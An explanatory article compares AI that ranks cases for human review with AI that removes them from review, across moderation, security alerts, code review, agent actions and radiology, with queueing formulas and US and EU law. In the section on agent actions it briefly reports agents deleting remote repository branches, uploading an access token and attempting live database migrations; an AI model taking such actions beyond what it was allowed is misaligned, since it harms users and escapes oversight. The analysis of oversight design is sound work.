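# AI that ranks cases for human review and AI that removes them: how the risks differ

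## Review queues and the two ways AI changes them

A review queue is a set of cases waiting for a person to judge them. A case may be a reported social media post, a proposed change to a computer program, a security alert, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Cases often arrive faster than people can check them, and many organisations use AI to score each one by how likely it is to be harmful. They then use the scores either to rank the cases, which changes the order in which people review them but keeps every case in the queue, or to remove some cases from review, so that no person will see them.

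Suppose that someone posts a stranger's home address under a jokey caption, and the AI gives the post a score of 3 out of 100. This is a miss, or false negative: the system has treated a harmful case as harmless. In a ranked queue of 10,000 posts the score puts this one near the bottom, and a moderator working down the list gets to it late, after a good many people have read the address. If the platform instead removes low-scoring posts from review, no moderator gets to it, and the post stays up unless somebody outside the process complains. (Removal from review concerns who looks at a case. Taking a post offline is a takedown, which is close to the opposite of what happens here.)

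The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates filtering, which removes alerts from review, from prioritisation, which ranks them. A filter passes or suppresses each alert, and the analysts' queue holds only the alerts that passed. A prioritisation model gives each alert a score, and the analysts start with the highest. But ranking becomes filtering as soon as somebody picks a threshold score below which alerts are dropped. The same model can therefore serve either purpose with exactly the same scores, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the model.

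### Four queues

In content moderation, the cases are posts or adverts and the reviewers are moderators. The large platforms employ tens of thousands of them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which AI acts on the clear violations and sends the uncertain posts to people. In the paper's model, a post keeps gaining views while it waits for review, so a missed violation does more harm the more people see it.

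Programmers submit code for review as a pull request, a bundle of changes that one or more colleagues read, comment on, and accept or reject. The changes aren't merged into the shared code until someone accepts them, so a long wait mostly delays the work, while a fault the reviewers miss ends up in the product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) includes one developer's account of an AI-written fix that solved one problem but introduced another, in how everyone views their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after the change had been merged.

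A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, and its cases are the alerts that detection software raises. A first-line analyst closes each alert or escalates it to more senior colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. An attack behind it can then carry on undetected. Auto-close means that software closes the alert without an analyst.

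The newest of the four queues holds actions proposed by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Each case is a single action, and the reviewer is traditionally the user, who must answer a permission prompt before the action can run. If the reviewer misses a harmful action, it takes effect at once. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, lists examples from an internal log: an agent deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another attempted migrations on a live database.

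These queues differ in what happens to a case by default while it waits for review. The post stays online and the attacker stays inside the network, but the pull request and the agent's command are on hold. The same delay can therefore be harmful in one queue and only annoying in another.

Both uses of AI are common, sometimes within one company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*. It ranks the posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. But Meta also writes that its technology may "automatically take action—or not" on posts that users have reported. If it takes no action, a report can be closed without anyone having read it. Meta has a similar arrangement for its programmers' work. *Automating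 Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes *RADAR*, a system that automatically approves code changes if they meet eligibility conditions and their risk scores fall within set thresholds. The paper's stated reason is that AI has made code easier to write while human review capacity has remained limited.

Anthropic went further with agent actions by having a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replace the user's approval. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans run in this mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts, so the human review that the classifier replaced was often quick. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route, and the system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row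 or twenty in a session.

The volunteer moderators of Reddit, a network of discussion forums, are a better example of ranking with nothing removed. The respondents in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) handled reports in different orders. Some began with posts that members had reported, because they put people before machines, and others began with posts that a filter might have caught by mistake. Several said that the order hardly mattered as long as they dealt with every item. These moderators chose the order themselves, but an AI ranking would also leave no item unreviewed if they kept to the same rule.

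AI can also remove cases from review at the top of the scale. When it takes down a post with a very high score, no moderator sees that case either. The error to worry about there is the false positive, a harmless case flagged as harmful, but the post's author can appeal. When AI misses a harmful case, there is often nobody to complain. A person whose address is posted online may not know about the post, and the owner of a network does not know about an alert that software closed.

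### Ten thousand cases a day

A hypothetical queue receives 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the prevalence (the share of harmful cases) is 1%. The AI scores every case and flags those above a threshold. It flags 90 of the harmful cases and 990 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
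| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses, including the post with the home address. The 990 false positives are only 10% of the harmless cases, but they far outnumber the 90 harmful cases caught, so a reviewer who opens a flagged case (top row) finds harm one time in twelve. Among the unflagged cases (second row), one in 892 is harmful. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these rates, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 9,900 cases out of 10,000, while the AI is right about 9,000.

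The 90% figure is a round number and isn't typical. Tsegai and colleagues tested their own system against five existing ways of using language models on 1,247 security alerts. The existing methods missed between 40% and 70% of the attack-related alerts, while the new system missed 3%.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten but produce more false positives, and raising it would do the reverse. Using two stages, as Anthropic's classifier does, is one way to reduce this tradeoff. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The second stage clears most of the false positives, but Anthropic found that it also lets through a few additional dangerous actions.

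Prevalence in real queues can be far below 1%. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of alerts from a working security operations centre. Analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% were related to successful attacks. If the invented AI screened these alerts with the same recall and false positive rate as before, it would still flag about 1,000 of every 10,000, though only one of the 10,000 would be related to a successful attack. Analysts would have to open about 1,100 flagged alerts to find each one related to a successful attack. About one in 90,000 unflagged alerts would be harmful. This is the base-rate problem, which Ndichu and colleagues regard as a main cause of exhaustion among analysts.

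The prevalence of harmful cases depends heavily on what counts as harmful, though. A further 27% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied came from failed attacks. Counting those as harmful raises the prevalence from one in ten thousand to more than a quarter. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to check that their designers defined "harmful" the same way.

Review capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can handle in a given time. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, the 1,080 flagged cases would fill about 34 eight-hour shifts every day, and all 10,000 would fill more than 300. Moderators and users at a permission prompt presumably need much less time per case, but they are also short of time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping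 up with pull requests had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% took the opposite view. Of the respondents asked about their use of AI in review, 13% had it rank pull requests against each other. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees speak of "skeleton teams" of moderators.

The example is unrealistic in that nobody who runs such a queue sees the whole table. Reviewers open the flagged cases, so they learn the first row. If no one opens the others, the organisation knows there are 8,920 of them but not whether ten or two hundred are harmful. To find out, it has to have people review a random selection of them, called an audit sample.

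### Why remove anything

Given all this, it may seem that ranking is simply the safer choice and that removal needs an excuse. There is a serious argument on the other side. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, pointed out that predicting well and choosing which cases get no human effort are separate problems, and they wrote the second one down. Divide the cases into a set S, which only the algorithm handles, and a set T, which people look at. Let g(x) be the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error on it after k units of effort. With B units of effort available in total, the task is to choose S, T and the effort for each case so as to minimise

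Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T, subject to Σ k ≤ B.

Removal is appealing because it lets people spend the effort budget B on T instead of S. In the paper's test on retinal photographs, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease, doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm that handled every image had 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and doctors used the time this freed to give extra opinions on the rest.

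So removing cases from review can reduce total error, but somebody has to estimate g(x) for each case before knowing the answer. The retina researchers could check their estimates because several doctors had graded each image in the evaluation set. A platform has no such grades for the posts it never reviews, and the home address is the kind of case where the estimated error is close to zero but the actual error is total.

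Designers of security filters respond by setting the threshold very cautiously. They treat suppressing an attack as far worse than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time, and they suppress as many alerts as they can while keeping misses within a set limit. In production, that limit is typically under 2% of malicious alerts, according to Ndichu and colleagues. The invented AI misses 10%, so by that standard its threshold is unfit for removing anything, though its scores might still make a useful ranking.

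### When the reviewers run out of time

That last judgment assumes that somebody works through the ranking to the end, but often nobody does. When Gocmen and colleagues add up the views that a harmful post collects, they have to allow for posts that no human ever reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Security researchers have a measure for this, the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision.

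When a ranked queue holds more cases than reviewers can read, there is a cutoff below which nobody looks. A manager may have chosen it, or it may just be where the reviewers ran out of time. If the post with the home address ranks 9,400th out of 10,000 and the moderators have time for 2,000, the post is still in the queue with a rank and a score, but no one will open it today. When does ranking still differ from removal if reviewers can't reach every case?

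## Establishing what happens to the lowest-ranked case

Ranking differs from removal only if a person eventually opens the case at the bottom of the list. Tracing the lowest-scored case from an ordinary day to its final outcome shows whether a real system ranks cases or in effect removes them. The vendor's description isn't enough, because "prioritisation" accurately describes both a queue that moderators finish every evening and one in which they never get past the first fifth.

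### Tracing one case

The trace should start where the AI assigns the score, because a filter may drop the case before it reaches the review queue, and the queue won't show that it is missing. Five questions are then enough to classify most systems, and records of real cases are a better source of answers than design documents.

1. *Does the case stay in the queue?* Check which account closed it. If a program marked the case as finished, approved it or hid it from the reviewers' screens, the AI removed it from review.
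2. *Does a person certainly reach it?* Reviewers who always take the highest score first get to the last case only if they can handle more cases than arrive, averaged over weeks. If 10,000 posts arrive each day and moderators can read 2,000, newer posts with higher scores will keep going ahead of the old one. A quick check is to search last month's records for low-scored cases that a person closed.
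3. *Does it expire?* Some software closes reports or inactive pull requests after a set number of days. Security teams delete old logs, after which an analyst can still open an alert but has little left to investigate. A ranking rule can have a similar effect. Meta's ranking takes into account how fast a post is spreading, so a post that has stopped spreading presumably sinks, even if it still shows somebody's home address.
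4. *What is the default while waiting?* Find out whether the post is visible, the code is live or the command has run before anyone looks.
5. *Can anyone reopen it?* This takes somebody who knows that the case exists, has a reason to ask and can get through to a person. An appeal may meet the same shortage of reviewers as the original case, and Meta has closed some appeals automatically.

The second question needs care because a reviewer can open a case and hardly look at it. Connie Lehman, a radiologist at Harvard, raised this problem with AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, when discussing AI that sorts mammograms (breast X-rays) by how suspicious they look. She asked whether it would be safe if radiologists came to say, "I barely look at the low-risk cases". Review times are a reasonable test. If moderators spend two minutes on high-scored posts and two seconds on low-scored ones, the low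 score has removed most of the review, even though every case is recorded as closed by a person.

The post with the home address is ranked 9,400th in a queue where moderators have time for 2,000. It stays in the queue and doesn't expire, so the platform can truthfully state that its AI removes nothing, but no moderator reaches it. Meanwhile, the post remains visible, and the one person with a reason to complain may not know about it.

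### Five arrangements

Most systems fit one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | The lowest-scored case | What the organisation learns about its misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking with full review | A person reads it soon enough that its place hardly matters | Reviewers can correct the AI's low scores |
| Ranking with long delay | A person reads it, perhaps weeks later | Reviewers can correct them, but late |
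| Ranking with a cutoff | It stays in the queue, but nobody reads it unless the workload falls | Nothing about cases below the cutoff |
| Removal with an audit sample | Software ends its review, and a person may happen to draw it | An estimate of how many there are |
| Removal without an audit sample | Software ends its review | Nothing, unless somebody complains or an incident exposes one |

The table is ordered by how much a low score can take away from a case, from least to most, which isn't quite the same as an order from safe to dangerous. Suppose one platform removes the 8,920 unflagged posts from review, except for a random sample of 200 that moderators read. The post with the home address then has a 2% chance of being read. That is poor protection for the person living there, but after a few weeks the platform will have a fair idea of how many such posts it is missing. A second platform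 ranks all 10,000 posts, reads the top 2,000 and samples none of the rest. There, the low-ranked post has no chance of being read, and the platform doesn't find out that it is missing such posts.

Ranking with a cutoff has one advantage over removal, because reviewers can read further down the list when they have more time. If the second platform doubled its moderators' hours, they would read down to number 4,000, and on a quiet holiday they might finish the list. Software that auto-closes low-scored cases closes them even when reviewers have time to read them. Anyone unsure which system is in use can ask what happened to the lowest-scored cases on the quietest day of the year.

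The same property makes the cutoff in a ranked list unstable. On a busy day, the cutoff moves up the list without anyone deciding that it should. When the AI removes cases instead, somebody has picked a threshold, and an auditor can ask that person to defend it.

Whether a case has had full review or a long delay depends on how the wait compares with the speed at which harm builds up, and that depends on the default. No fixed number of hours separates the two. A radiologist can leave a routine screening mammogram until the end of the afternoon without harming the patient, but an hour is a long delay for a scan of a patient having a stroke. Much of the triage software on the American market is for such urgent scans. *AI in imaging* examined one product category for triage software and found that 69% of the devices analysed head scans for acute brain injuries such as strokes and bleeding.

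### What waiting costs

| Case | Default while waiting | Cost of a delay | If nobody ever reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported post | The post stays online | More people see a harmful post | The post stays up |
| Security alert | Any attacker stays in the network | The attack continues | The attack continues |
| Pull request | The change stays unmerged | The work is late | The change never goes in |
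| Agent's action | The command doesn't run | The task stalls | The task fails |

In the first two rows, the organisation lets things continue until a reviewer stops them, while in the last two it holds everything until a reviewer releases it. This determines whether a delay in review mainly slows down harmless cases or gives harmful ones more time to do damage. For example, if a queue of 10,000 cases contains 100 harmful ones and the organisation holds them all, a one-day delay holds up the 9,900 harmless cases for another day, but the harmful ones do no damage in the meantime. If the organisation doesn't hold them, the harmless cases continue as they should, but the 100 harmful ones have another day to do damage.

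A cutoff also has opposite effects in the two kinds of queue. A reported post that falls below it stays up, as if approved, while a pull request stays unmerged, as if refused. A developer whose change has been stuck for three weeks will ask about it, but nobody is waiting for a verdict on a low-scoring harmful post, except the person who reported it, if there is one. Managers therefore tend to hear about a backlog early when cases are held until review, and can go a long time without hearing about one when cases aren't held.

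The effect of removing a case from review also depends on what is being reviewed. To remove a pull request, software has to approve it, as Meta's *RADAR* does, or reject it. Approval puts the code into the product, so a harmful change that the software missed starts to do harm at the moment of removal. The same is true of agent actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Removing a post from review leaves it where it was, and because the site looks the same afterward, the step is easy to take and easy to overlook.

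The four defaults in the table are the usual ones, but designers can change them. A forum can hold a new member's posts until a moderator has seen them. Security software can cut a suspicious computer off from the network before an analyst looks at the alert. Code review has both defaults, because a warning can concern a proposed change that is still on hold or a fault already in the product that customers may be running. A designer who can't afford more reviewers may still be able to choose a safer default, though it would delay many harmless cases.

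### The written line in American device law

US medical device law explicitly distinguishes ranking cases from removing them. 21 CFR 892.2080 covers radiology triage software, which flags urgent scans so that doctors can read them sooner. In FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the definition includes the sentence "The device does not remove cases from a reading queue." The software must also run in parallel with standard care, which "remains the default option for all cases". The manufacturer must show that the triage works, for instance by measuring whether doctors get to urgent scans sooner, and describe on the label the situations where the software may fail.

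One product in this category is cmTriage, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2019. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces, the software marks a mammogram as "Suspicious" or leaves the field blank, and radiologists remain responsible for reviewing every exam. The manufacturer tested it on 400 mammograms with confirmed cancer and 855 normal ones. It flagged 86.9% of the cancers, so it left the field blank for about 52. Under the regulation, those 52 mammograms keep their ordinary place on the radiologist's list, but the error rate would be alarming if a blank field meant that no one read the scan.

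Two of the five questions have clear answers here. The case stays in the queue, and a person reaches it. The second answer depends on the hospital, though, where a doctor has to write a report for each patient. A social media platform that bought equally modest software would have no such obligation to review every case.

If a short-staffed hospital used cleared triage software and stopped reading the bottom half of the list, the software would still satisfy the sentence about the reading queue, because it had removed nothing. The hospital would have abandoned standard care for half its patients, but 892.2080 is a device rule, and its requirements fall on the manufacturer. The regulation clearly distinguishes the two products but does not govern hospital staffing.

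AI that removes cases from human review is called rule-out software. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), most of whose authors work at the FDA, describes it as AI that takes scans out of the radiologist's queue when it judges them free of disease. Researchers often test such software on scans that radiologists have already read, by counting a scan as negative whenever the AI would have removed it. In such a test, the share of cancers caught and the number of false positives can only stay level or fall, because the AI can cancel a radiologist's positive findings but can't add any. In one Norwegian dataset that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists had detected cancer in 0.61% of screenings. That figure would have been 0.60% if AI had removed 30% of the cases, 0.58% if it had removed 50%, and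 0.53% if it had removed 70%.

The difference between ranking and removal shows up most plainly when the scores are the same. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source model over 114,229 past mammograms. At one threshold the model would have ruled out 75% of them, including 223 from patients with cancer. Radiologists had caught 141 of the 223 at the time. Had the hospital used these scores only to rank the scans, and read them all, radiologists would still have had the chance to catch those 141. Had it used them for removal, nobody would have looked. (Radiologists missed the other 82 as well, so removal would have made no difference to them.)

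However, radiologists with fewer and more suspicious scans to read might catch some cancers that they now miss. Bernstein and colleagues modelled this at a more cautious threshold, where the AI rules out 36% of scans and misses 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had missed among the remaining scans, these extra detections would offset the 30 missed by the AI. If they found only 10%, about 17 more patients would go undiagnosed than before. The true rate is unknown, and the paper presents these percentages as hypothetical.

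In the US, rule-out software for mammograms would need its own authorisation as autonomous AI. Mohammad Elhakim, a radiology researcher in Denmark, told AuntMinnie that, as far as he knew, no mammography product had such authorisation. The FDA has authorised autonomous AI for other uses, beginning in 2018 with *IDx-DR*, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt triage software and three types of software that detect or diagnose disease from the 510(k) process (Federal Register, 2025; docket FDA-2025-P-5560). Under 510(k), manufacturers must normally notify the FDA before they sell a new product and show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The exemption would have covered only manufacturers that had already obtained a clearance of the relevant kind, and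 they would have had to monitor their products after sale and train users. The existing special controls would have stayed in force. Exempt triage software would still have had to leave every case in the queue, but the FDA would no longer have checked the manufacturer's evidence before the product went on sale.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. The petition had drawn more than 45 public comments (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*), most of which opposed the exemption (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The American College of Radiology (2026) had reported its members' worry that the work of checking the software would shift to hospitals and clinics, many of which lack the resources for it.

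The FDA gave one of its reasons in reply to Harrison.ai's argument that radiologists would readily notice a change in a product's performance because they look at the images themselves. The FDA said that nobody may know whether a particular patient has the disease until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. It was discussing software whose users still see every scan. With rule-out software, even that imperfect check would be lost for the removed scans, because no radiologist would see them.

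Europe has gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first clearance of its kind for breast screening. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist still reads every exam that the AI doesn't class as clearly normal. Vara credits much of the certification to its monitoring software, which tracks each site's cancer detection rate and the rate at which the site calls women back for more tests. If either rate moves outside its limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every exam.

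That is a more serious safeguard than most removal systems have, but neither account mentions radiologists rereading a random sample of the cleared scans. Without that, a missed cancer would typically be found only when the patient developed symptoms or came back for her next screening. The Next Web also points out that the main study behind the certification, with 463,094 women in Germany, tested AI as a support for radiologists who were still reading the scans, so it doesn't show what happens when they stop.

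### When a score counts as a decision in EU law

Nobody has written as explicit a rule for the other queues. Three EU laws address the problem indirectly, through the question of whether a score is in effect a decision. One test case is an employer whose AI ranks 400 job applications and whose recruiters read only the top 200.

The first law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a loan applicant because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it merely supplied information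 and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this argument because it would leave a gap in the law's protection. The agency, which could explain the score, would not count as having made a decision, and the lender that did make the decision generally couldn't explain the score. An organisation that only ranks people might make a similar argument, that it has made no decision yet.

The employer's ranking looks worse than SCHUFA's score, because the lender could have weighed other information, while no recruiter considers applicant number 350 at all. The employer could argue that a person chose to stop at 200, but this seems weak because that person formed no view of any applicant below the cutoff. A recruiter who properly reads an application from the top 200 can depart from the score, so the same ranking can amount to advice about half of the applicants and an automated decision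 for the other half.

Article 22 allows such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. With a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the result, which amounts to a right to have the case reopened. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword the article, so a designer should check the text in force. The article is also of limited use for the four queues in the previous section, because closing a security alert or merging a code change is rarely a decision about a person. If a low score on another user's post leaves someone's home address online, that person is certainly affected, but it is less clear that the score is a decision about them.

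The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and providers of such systems have duties that include designing for human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or a "preparatory task" to a human assessment. Ranking applications for a recruiter sounds like a preparatory task.

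The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, make that reading hard to defend. The Commission wants the four conditions interpreted narrowly and, in a passage quoted by the AI governance company Enzai, adds that the system "should not materially influence the outcome of the decision". A ranking might qualify if recruiters read it to the end, but if nobody reads the bottom half, the ranking decides the outcome for 200 people. Splitting the product into one program that ranks and another that sends the rejections probably wouldn't help. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a component of a larger system can't use the exemption if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

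The employer would probably fail at an earlier point anyway. A commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* stresses that a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. The Act also treats some rankings as high-risk in themselves, including AI that prioritizes emergency calls for dispatch, even if every caller eventually gets an ambulance. This fits the earlier point about defaults, since a caller's condition can worsen during the wait. Content moderation, code review and security alerts are not on the Annex III list as such, so most operators of those queues won't face this test.

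None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the date for systems on the Annex III list, after EU lawmakers postponed it this year. For AI in medical devices such as Vara's, The Next Web gives 2 August 2028. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft guidelines to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The final guidelines will not be legally binding.

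The Digital Services Act is the most relevant law for reported posts. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about moderation decisions, including a decision to leave a reported post up. Under Article 20(6), a platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. No such rule covers the first decision, so a platform may have software close a report that nobody has read, as long as qualified staff are involved if the reporter complains.

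If software closes the reports in the half of a queue that nobody reads, and the platform tells the reporters, each of them can complain about that decision under Article 20. If the reports stay in the queue, there is no decision to complain about. Oddly, someone who has reported a post containing their own home address is therefore better off in this respect if the report is closed than if it stays in the queue unread. The platform would still be at fault for leaving it there, because Article 16(6) requires timely decisions on reports of illegal content. But the reporter would first have to conclude that no reply was coming, and then take the matter to a regulator.

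A platform can also rank its queue of complaints. If its staff then read only the top half and software rejects the rest, the platform might argue that the word "supervision" allows this, because staff can supervise a system without reading each complaint. That argument might be adequate when staff check the software's proposed answers and can overrule them, but it is much harder to defend for complaints that no member of staff will ever open.

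## Calculating the cost of a wrong low score

A harmful case with a low score may never reach a reviewer, or it may reach one too late to help. Simple arithmetic on the running example gives the number of harmful cases that nobody opens. Calculating how many are opened too late requires knowing how long cases wait, which queueing theory has formulas for.

### Cases that nobody opens

In the running example, the AI flags 1,080 of the day's 10,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose for now that reviewers recognise every harmful case they open. In practice they miss some, which matters when comparing AI checks with human approval. If the organisation removes the 8,920 unflagged cases from review, it misses the 10 harmful ones among them, and hiring more reviewers won't reduce that number.

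If the organisation ranks the cases instead, its misses depend on its review capacity, C. Reviewers open the 1,080 flagged cases and then C − 1,080 of the others. If they take the others in random order, the expected number of misses is

10 × (10,000 − C) / 8,920.

| Review capacity per day | Misses with ranking | Misses with removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 9.0 | 10 |
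| 1,080 | 10 | 10 |

If reviewers can read fewer than 1,080 cases, they can't finish the flagged ones, and both arrangements do much worse. If they can read only 500, about 58 of the 100 harmful cases go unread.

So a ranking with a fixed review budget acts as a filter, and staffing sets its threshold. If 12,000 cases arrive one day with the same share of harmful ones, and reviewers can still handle only 5,000, the expected misses rise from 5.6 to nearly 8. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of teams that check AI output. In the model, checking one draft keeps every other task waiting, so the best policy as the queue grows is to check only riskier drafts and let more of the others through unchecked.

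With one harmful case in every 892 unflagged ones, a moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post needs most of a working day to find one more harmful post. For security alerts that take 15 minutes each, finding one more harmful case takes about 28 eight-hour shifts. This helps explain why reviewers stop where they do.

The assumption of random order is usually too pessimistic, because scores carry some information even below the threshold. If most of the ten harmful cases score just below it, reviewers can catch them by reading a little further, but they may be further down. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a removal system in which no eye doctor reviews the images that the AI clears. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the lost recall for diabetic eye disease with a little more reviewing. For age-related macular degeneration, another eye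 disease, it recovered little, although it added much more work. Several of the missed images had unusual or overlapping features.

The expected number of misses also may not show what happens to a particular case. The post with the home address, ranked 9,400th, goes unread whenever reviewers can read fewer than 9,400 posts.

### How long the others wait

The daily count drops unread cases at the end of each day. In a real ranking they stay, and reviewers may get to them the next day. The wait can be estimated using the simplest queue with two priority classes. One reviewer takes flagged cases first and finishes each case before starting another. Within each class, the oldest case goes first. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around the same average for both classes (Poisson arrivals and exponential review times).

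The formulas need these symbols:

- λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, and λ₁ the number of those that the AI flags.
- μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour.
- ρ = λ/μ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that all arriving cases need.
- ρ₁ = λ₁/μ is the share that flagged cases need.
- W₀ is the average time until the reviewer finishes the case already in hand when a new one arrives.
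- W₁ and W₂ are the average waits of flagged and unflagged cases before their reviews start.

As long as ρ is below 1,

W₀ = ρ/μ

W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

A flagged case waits only for the review in progress and the flagged cases ahead of it. An unflagged case waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged cases that arrive while it waits. Without ranking, every case would wait W₀/(1 − ρ) on average. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for several priority classes and unequal review times, which reduces to these formulas under the assumptions here.

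Suppose that the reviewer handles 10 cases an hour and the AI flags 10% of arrivals.

| Arrivals per hour | Flagged cases wait | The rest wait | All cases, without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 minutes | 59 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 9.9 | 6.6 minutes | 11 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 11 | 6.7 minutes | Longer and longer | Longer and longer |

When arrivals rise 10%, from 9 to 9.9 an hour, the wait for unflagged cases grows from one hour to 11 hours. Someone who watched only the flagged cases would see the wait grow by about 40 seconds.

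At 11 arrivals an hour the reviewer is always busy, so W₀ is the average review time of 6 minutes, and the formula for W₂ no longer applies. Flagged cases take up 1.1 reviews an hour, which leaves 8.9 for the 9.9 unflagged cases that arrive. The backlog therefore grows by one case an hour. After 30 days of round-the-clock work it reaches about 720 cases, and a new unflagged case will wait more than three days. If the reviewer works strictly in score order instead of taking the oldest first, fewer cases have long waits, but the lowest-scored cases, about one in eleven of all arrivals, are never read.

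*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, caps the time an institution spends on review in each period. The paper shows that the cap limits reviewers' workload, which protects the quality of each review, but doesn't by itself limit the backlog or the delay, including the delay for a case wrongly given a low score.

The table also shows that ranking causes little of the delay. An unflagged case waits 1/(1 − ρ₁) times as long as it would in a queue without ranking, or about 10% longer in this example. The rest of the delay comes from the load. The factor grows if the AI flags more cases. At 9 arrivals an hour, an AI that flagged half of them would make the others wait 98 minutes instead of 59. Ranking redistributes waiting time without changing the average over all cases, which is 54 minutes with or without ranking in the first row of the table.

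Ranking helps harmful cases as a group because most of them move to the front. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, write their average wait as

recall × W₁ + (1 − recall) × W₂.

With a recall of 90% and 9.9 arrivals an hour, harmful cases wait 72 minutes on average, compared with 9.9 hours without ranking. A manager could fairly report this as a large improvement, but 66 of the 72 minutes come from the tenth of harmful cases that the AI scored low, which wait an average of 11 hours.

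Larger teams do somewhat better at the same load, because they are less likely to all be busy at once. *SARC* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI agents, gives the standard formula for several operators who share a queue. By that formula, ten reviewers who each handle one case an hour would cut the average wait at 9 arrivals an hour from 54 minutes to 40. With ranking, the unflagged cases would wait about 44 minutes. Beyond the limit of 10 arrivals an hour, though, the larger team's backlog grows just as fast.

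### When late is the same as never

Suppose that harm is complete after a deadline of D hours. Everyone likely to misuse the home address has seen it, or the attacker has copied the files and left. A review after that point may still be useful for the records, but it prevents nothing. The share of harmful cases that reviewers catch in time is

recall × P(W₁ ≤ D) + (1 − recall) × P(W₂ ≤ D),

where P(W₁ ≤ D) is the probability that a flagged case waits no longer than the deadline, and P(W₂ ≤ D) is the same for an unflagged one. Removal amounts to setting the last probability to zero. If low-scored cases always wait longer than D, ranking does the same, and the two arrangements catch exactly the same cases.

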